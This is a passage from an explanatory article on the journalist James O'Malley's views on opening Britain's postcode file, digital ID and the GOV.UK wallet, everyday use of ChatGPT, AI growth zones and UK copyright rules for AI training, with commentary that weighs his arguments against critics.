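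O'Malley set out three solutions from a briefing by the Centre for Public Data, a group that works on the quality and availability of public data:

- The government could pass a law moving the file to a new public body.
- It could leave the file with Royal Mail and order the company to publish it for free, though some intellectual property restrictions might survive.
- Ordnance Survey could, as O'Malley understood the proposal, buy a licence that covered everyone.

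He had no strong preference.

The main difficulty is who pays. O'Malley said that taking address management back from Royal Mail would cost "low-ish millions", but someone also has to keep the file up to date every year. A reader commenting on the article gave the file's revenue in 2005–06 as £18 million and its profit as less than £2 million, which would put the running costs at over £16 million. These figures are old and second-hand, but they suggest a continuing cost that O'Malley's estimate leaves out. It might still be worth paying if enough businesses and researchers used the data. Other readers discussed a compromise of making older versions of the file free and charging only for rapid updates.

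The campaign got some attention. O'Malley wrote that in 2023 he had "memed" himself into a meeting with Jonathan Reynolds, then Labour's shadow business secretary, and he wrote in the headline of *Odds and Ends #1* that Labour supported the idea "(sort of)". In February 2024, he reported in *Odds and Ends #29* that "big names" were backing an amendment to open the file. The think tank UKDayOne later published a paper with his name on it. In *A significant UK think-tanking is backing the campaign*, he said that Peter Wells and Anna Powell-Smith had done all the work and he had contributed only the phrase "innovation tax".

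The open-data specialist Owen Boswarva, who mentions O'Malley's campaign, has called national address data a "white whale" that campaigners are unlikely to catch. The government does not appear to have opened the file by December 2026. Boswarva's site lists five councils, including Burnley and Gosport, that released their Council Tax address lists as open data in November 2026, providing a partial substitute.

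### Digital ID and the GOV.UK app

O'Malley was sceptical of identity cards until 2025, when the think tank Labour Together proposed a "BritCard", a digital ID on a phone that would prove someone's right to work or rent a home. In *The "BritCard" digital ID proposal is a good idea*, he argued that the checks already exist and would be too politically damaging for any government to drop, so the state might as well make them easy. He described the existing checks as very difficult, especially for immigrants who have to dig through years of paperwork.

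He also thought digital proof could protect people from the state. In the Windrush scandal, the government wrongly deported long-term legal residents because they lacked documents. This is a good argument if the official records are right, but a digital ID can only show what is in the database. Wells, his ally on postcodes, doubted that there could be an up-to-date record of everyone entitled to be in the country.

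The civil liberties objection was that a future government could misuse BritCard. The Labour MP Clive Lewis called it a ready-made surveillance state for Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, to "pick up and run with". O'Malley borrowed his reply from Kirsty Innes, one of the paper's authors, who said an oppressive government could build its own ID system anyway, so it was better to build one now with legal and technical safeguards. That is true but incomplete, and it is in tension with O'Malley's argument that BritCard was practical because the government had already built most of the parts. Those parts would also make it easier for a government to misuse an ID system.

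EFF, the American digital rights group, criticised the stated purpose of digital ID, saying there was little evidence that it would reduce illegal immigration. It also pointed out that right-to-work checks already existed. O'Malley had said only that the policy might help reduce illegal immigration, and his argument about convenience doesn't depend on whether it does.

Keir Starmer's government announced a digital ID in September 2025. In *How the government's new digital ID will work*, O'Malley called it "more-or-less a wholesale copy and paste" of the Labour Together paper. He had thought the political benefit was "pretty obvious", but public support fell after the announcement, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. In *The Building Blocks For Labour's Digital ID Plans Already Exist*, O'Malley (2025) answered people who doubted the scheme would ever happen by describing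 the technology already in place. The doubters turned out to be right, for political reasons. In January 2026 the government dropped its plan to make the ID compulsory for workers, as Roberts (2026) noted in *The problem with digital-IDs*. Andy Burnham's government later scrapped the state-issued ID.

The parts still there include One Login, a single account for government websites, and the GOV.UK app. O'Malley expected the app to become the centre of people's dealings with the state, "basically Facebook but for your government interactions". It is meant to include a wallet for official credentials such as driving licences.

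He thought the wallet could change how departments work. Someone claiming a sickness benefit may now have to give the benefits department a doctor's letter. With a wallet, the doctor could issue a digital credential confirming that the patient qualifies, and the department wouldn't need to see any medical details. The same method could work for free school meals or disabled parking badges. O'Malley took the idea of credentials from *Platformland*, a book by the digital government specialist Richard Pope, who was nervous about presenting them all as a single "card".

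O'Malley often used the word "eventually" when describing all this. In mid-2025 One Login handled services such as import licences and Welsh fishing permits, but the big tax and benefits services had yet to move over. City AM's *Labour's digital ID by the backdoor will be a honey pot for hackers* made the main objections to the wallet, that it would be a target for criminals and that many people can't or don't want to identify themselves digitally. O'Malley's case for convenience doesn't address the second objection. People without a suitable phone would need a paper or face-to-face route that works just as well, and departments would have to keep paying for it.

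After the state-issued ID was scrapped, the Institute for Government expected the wallet to continue and right-to-work checks to become digital anyway, with private companies doing the verification.

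## Opinion on AI: language models and copyright

O'Malley defended the government's digital wallet mainly for its convenience, and he makes much the same case for large language models (LLMs). In late 2025 he saw a Bluesky post in which the American political commentator Molly Jong-Fast seemed to find no value in AI. He found this "completely alien" because they do similar jobs and he was using ChatGPT more or less constantly. He replied that December with *How AI has made my life better*, a long list of what he used it for.

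### Using ChatGPT every day

Most of the uses O'Malley lists for ChatGPT are mundane. It had largely replaced Google for him. When he starts an article, he has it compile a research summary, such as the history of attempts to change the Sunday trading laws, and before a podcast interview he has it write a briefing on the guest's opinions. He usually pastes in a finished essay with the instruction "Factcheck this", then asks for a list of spelling and grammar mistakes without criticism of the tone, because earlier versions had responded with instructions to take out the jokes. He also uses ChatGPT to write the command that turns each podcast into a YouTube video, and he once had it monitor the Spanish-language web for a couple of weeks until tickets went on sale for a wrestling show in Mexico City. He says he still writes all the words in the newsletter himself.

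O'Malley thought other people were less impressed partly because they were using worse models. He used GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Many people had only tried models built to reply instantly, like the one behind Google's search summaries. One of these instant models also failed to help him when he showed it a bathroom door handle that wouldn't come apart. It kept repeating the same useless suggestion until his partner hit the handle with a mallet.

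The other reason was that he would accept an answer such as a list of sights in Tokyo without checking it, but he checked the references for anything he planned to publish.

This is a believable account of how a careful person gets good results, but it can't show how many mistakes got through. O'Malley wrote that the fact-checking "definitely reduces errors", and it probably does, though he only sees the errors it catches. If ChatGPT also did the background research, it could make the same mistake again when checking the facts, so clicking through to the sources is the most important part of his routine.

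O'Malley compared LLMs to a washing machine, which would be useful even if some of the most annoying people on Earth ran "Big Washing Machine". This is a fair answer to people who reject LLMs because of who owns them. It is a weaker answer to people who object to how the companies made them, because building a washing machine didn't require copying large numbers of novels.

O'Malley called himself "definitely an outlier" in his profession and social circles for his "naive AI boosterism". His readers mostly agreed with him. One suggested that people wrongly compare AI with perfection instead of with what they had before. Unconvinced readers gave more specific reasons. A professional programmer had found coding models of little use for very specialised work. Another reader asked whether finding hidden errors in an unfamiliar answer took as long as doing the research from scratch. A third found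 reviewing a chatbot's answers unpleasant, so never did it often enough to get good at it. O'Malley's two explanations don't cover this last case, and a better model might not help.

### The argument with Martin Robbins

Martin Robbins, O'Malley's podcast co-host, is his most persistent critic on AI. On 11 August 2025, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5, the two went without their usual guest and spent the whole episode arguing about AI. According to the programme notes on My Podcast Data, Robbins argued that the "tech bro hype is out of control", while O'Malley, "a wide-eyed optimist", argued that LLMs might be a significant technology after all.

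Both could easily be true. The real disagreement seems to be over O'Malley's bigger claim that AI would "eat the world", which he still defended in an essay the notes linked to a week later. The hosts argued about it again on 9 February 2026, in an episode called "Does AI make you stupid?", after a study cast doubt on whether AI would raise productivity much.

Eight days later, O'Malley (2026), in *How I've used AI to improve my work*, described an improvement in AI coding tools that helps his side of the debate. He had taught himself some programming as a teenager and, since ChatGPT launched in 2022, had been asking it for scripts and pasting in the code. With newer tools like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the user points the system at a folder and it writes and edits the files there by itself. O'Malley called the latest Codex "incredible" and said he regularly used several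 applications he had built with it over a couple of weeks. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought AI coding had crossed a threshold around December 2025.

Progress since then has supported O'Malley's view of what the models can do. In his December essay, he noted that he wasn't a mathematician looking for precise proofs. It was sensible to exclude that use at the time, but AI systems have since found proofs for major open problems.

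Robbins's doubt about productivity is harder to settle this way. O'Malley is self-employed and builds tools for himself, so he keeps any time he saves. In a large organisation, somebody may have to check the output, or the work may have to wait for a meeting, so even an extremely capable model can take years to affect the economic figures.

### Schools and data centres

In early 2025, O'Malley applied his view to teaching. The Department for Education had published a paper on generative AI in which it welcomed help with marking and paperwork but was much more cautious about pupils using AI themselves. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said AI would let teachers concentrate on "what they do best—teaching". In *AI is going to break how schools work*, O'Malley replied that nobody wanted to discuss the awkward possibility that AI could do the teaching too. He expected a backlash from parents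 and the education unions, which are powerful inside the Labour Party, but doubted that "everyone can keep up this pretence" for long.

He gave his reasons only to paying subscribers. In the free opening, he argues well that ministers were avoiding the subject, but he doesn't show that AI would teach well. Schools also look after children all day, which even a very good automated tutor wouldn't do.

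*What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?* (February 2026), O'Malley's essay on data centres, is more sceptical. It tries to find out what would actually happen in the five "AI growth zones" the government had announced. According to government plans, Britain needs 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, about three times what it has. In the zones, the government offers developers faster planning decisions, priority in the queue for a grid connection and cheaper electricity. It also presents the policy as help for poorer regions. The South Wales zone, for example, is supposed to bring £10 billion of investment and 5,000 jobs.

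O'Malley doubted the regional part, because data centres run with as few staff as possible and the engineers who use them can work in London or Manchester. Councils will keep the growth in business rates for 25 years, which the government values at £5 million to £10 million a year for each council. He calculated that this would add "an extra 1% or so" to the £383.3 million budget of Bridgend council in South Wales. £10 million would add about 2.6%, which is still small.

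He concluded that the zones' locations were chosen because of electricity. Culham in Oxfordshire, which isn't a struggling area, uses the site of an experimental fusion reactor that needed an enormous grid connection. The Blyth site used to be a power station, and the Bridgend site was a Ford plant. The only location he couldn't explain was Lanarkshire in Scotland, where the government promised 500 megawatts of renewable power on site. He suspected that this would need a lot of batteries, and that ministers had wanted a zone in Scotland "to stop people complaining".

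His doubts about Lanarkshire look justified. AInauten's *What are Britain's AI growth zones*, which summarises a later Guardian report, says internal material treated the power supply there as unresolved while public messaging promised on-site renewables.

O'Malley supported the policy anyway. He called the regional pitch a "useful deceit", because he thought Britain needed the data centres and the promise of money would help win local arguments. That is an odd position for a writer who dislikes government spin. If people in Bridgend accept a data centre because they expect 5,000 jobs and the jobs don't come, the next project will be harder to sell.

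### The case for letting AI companies train

One reason O'Malley gives for building data centres is that British companies need somewhere to train models. Copyright law affects whether they can do so legally. The issue is text and data mining (TDM), the automated copying and analysis of existing works, including copying to train AI models. Governments have been consulting on it since 2021, a year before ChatGPT. O'Malley, in *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position on the AI/copyright debate* (spring 2026), made his most developed argument about AI policy. It goes roughly like this:

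1. Copyright works across borders because treaties make countries recognise each other's rights, and no such treaty covers AI training.
2. Japan, Singapore and the United States all allow training on copyrighted works to some extent.
3. AI companies will therefore train on British works abroad, whatever British law says.
4. Restricting training in Britain would put off AI companies without protecting creators.
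5. So Britain should allow training, and support the arts in other ways.

He compared the decision to the one over the Irish border after Brexit. Politicians spent years on ingenious schemes, but the customs border had to go either on the island of Ireland or in the Irish Sea. He thought Britain again had two unpopular options with AI and was pretending there was a third.

The first step is mostly right, though existing treaties have some bearing. The Berne Convention, which O'Malley mentions, lets countries make exceptions to an author's control over copying only if the exceptions don't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. Lawyers can argue that AI training does both. Settling the question would take a long dispute between governments, and companies can carry on training in the meantime.

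The second step is shakier for the United States, the most important of his three countries. American companies rely on fair use, a flexible exception that courts apply case by case. According to the law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, whether training qualifies as fair use is the most important copyright issue American courts will decide. In one of the cases, brought by the Authors Guild, a New York judge refused to dismiss a claim against OpenAI in October 2025. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag has written about the case.

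Still, companies haven't waited for the courts. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the centre-right think tank Onward, says that none of the most prominent LLMs is trained in the UK and blames uncertainty in British copyright law for sending developers elsewhere.

### Rules for models trained abroad

The third step is the weakest. O'Malley wrote that the only way to stop foreign companies using British works would be to persuade other countries to change their rules, which he thought obviously wouldn't happen. But a government can also set conditions on what companies sell in its own market, as Britain does with cars and medicines.

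The European Union has done this. Its AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from TDM under the 2019 Copyright Directive. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in the EU by using lower copyright standards elsewhere.

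Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create obligations by themselves, and it is debatable how far the EU can regulate copying that happens in California. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a company might withhold a model from it rather than comply with a strict rule. But if Britain copied the EU's rule, companies that already comply with it would have little extra to do. O'Malley, whose own podcast's notes call him an "arch-Remainer", doesn't discuss this option.

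He could reply that such rules are hard to enforce. Sound On Sound, a music technology magazine, raised this problem with the British government's earlier proposal to allow training unless rightsholders opted out. It thought the plan might be reasonable if it could be made to work, but asked how officials would audit what Google or DeepSeek said about their training data. Another problem is the work companies have already copied. The Idler's *AI why copyright benefits all* compares taking a work out of a trained model to un-baking a cake to get some of the sugar back. This suggests a new rule would come too late for existing models, but it could still apply to the new ones companies keep training.

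O'Malley is more convincing when he argues that an opt-out wouldn't shield anyone from competition. He imagined a "forcefield" around Abbey Road, Pinewood Studios and the *Bake Off* tent that kept all British work out of the training data. Even then, AI would change what audiences around the world watch and how studios make it, and British creators depend on those audiences.

### Who would pay, and who would get the money

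Many creators are asking to be paid, and telling them that payment won't stop AI from changing their industry doesn't address that request. One reader made this objection under the essay, writing that AI companies could have all the training material they wanted and would "just have to pay".

O'Malley gave two reasons why compulsory licensing wouldn't work. The first is that royalties would require knowing which works contributed to a given answer, which may be impossible. He compared it to asking someone what they know about the First World War. They might draw on school lessons, several books, *Blackadder Goes Forth* and conversations in the pub, and couldn't say where each fact came from.

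The analogy works well for royalties on each answer, but a company can also pay a publisher a fixed sum for access to its archive. AI companies have already signed deals with big rightsholders. Goldman (2025), in *AI and copyright is a logic puzzle no one can solve*, noted one between the *New York Times* and Amazon, and Sag wrote about a partnership between Disney and OpenAI that December.

These deals show that payment is possible, but not that it would reach most creators. Sag thinks licensing can't solve the training-data problem. Verso Books' *Labor Not Property*, which supports resistance to AI companies, argues that a fight over copyright will mainly benefit labels and licensing companies. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) warns that a licensing requirement could make useful research prohibitively expensive. O'Malley made a related argument in 2019, when he said the EU directive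 would make the biggest technology companies harder to beat. They can afford licences that a start-up can't. He doesn't use this argument in the 2026 essay.

His second reason was economic. In its impact assessment, the government said that a licensing requirement "could dampen UK development and adoption of AI" and hold back growth, including in the creative industries. O'Malley presented this as a finding that the compromise wouldn't be good for the economy, which is a firmer claim than the assessment made.

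O'Malley was more careful with the lobbyists' figures, reporting both sides' work without basing his argument on either. Public First, working for Microsoft, estimated that AI could add £510 billion to Britain's GDP under the most permissive rules and £290 billion under highly restrictive ones. The News Media Association, which represents publishers, paid Oliver and Ohlbaum to challenge the assumptions behind these numbers. Even on Microsoft's figures, more than half of the gain would arrive under tight restrictions, so the copyright decision is worth at most £220 billion.

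O'Malley gave Anthropic, the company behind Claude, as an example of what was at stake. The British government and the Mayor of London were trying to persuade it to move its headquarters to London after it fell out with the US defence secretary over mass surveillance. He thought it would be much less likely to come if it could face legal trouble for training its models there.

But a company doesn't have to train its models where it has its headquarters. Onward gives the example of Stability AI, which is based in London and says it does all its training outside the UK. O'Malley had made a similar point in the growth zones essay, where he said technology companies choose office locations for the nearby engineers and bars and don't need to be near the servers. Clearer rules might bring more training to Britain, but Anthropic could move to London without them.

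### Support for the arts

As an alternative for creators, O'Malley suggests that Britain could use some of the extra wealth from AI to subsidise the arts, but he doesn't say how much or how the subsidy would work. It would also depend on Britain collecting tax from the AI boom.

O'Malley also thinks human-made work will survive by itself. He expects people to keep paying a premium for it because they care about the person who made it, and because a personalised film can't replace singing along with a crowd at a gig. His evidence is YouTube, where creators have an unusually direct connection with their fans. He admits a personal stake, since his newsletter depends on the same kind of connection.

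This is plausible for musicians with fans and columnists with subscribers, but it doesn't help people whose audience never knew their names. O'Malley was one of them when he ghost-wrote for corporate websites. Illustrators of stock images and composers of background music are in much the same position.

It is unclear whether O'Malley has always held this view. The podcast notes for 28 April 2025 on My Podcast Data link to "James's solution to the AI/copyright problem" but don't describe it. A year later he wrote that any decision would make "a whole bunch of people extremely unhappy".

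The government had put off that decision a month before his essay. It had been fairly keen on permissive rules, but backed away and published the impact assessment and a report on its consultation without choosing an option. O'Malley summed up its official position with a drawing of a shrug. Britain has changed prime minister since then, so that position may change.

### AI risk

In his essays on ChatGPT, growth zones and copyright, O'Malley doesn't take a position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or how governments should regulate its safety. When he brings up Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for mass surveillance, he treats it as a reason for the company to leave America.

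O'Malley comes closest to the subject in a list of things he asks ChatGPT. Under "Exploring stupid ideas", he includes a conversation about how a society could keep order if anyone with £1,000 could build a nuclear bomb. It led to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some inventions could devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at preventing their misuse. ChatGPT proposed constant surveillance and collective punishment. O'Malley had it write a short story set in that world, which he thought was half-decent.

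In April 2025, the podcast also covered AI welfare, the ethical question of whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to take into account. The hosts interviewed Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher whose non-profit, Eleos, works on the issue.
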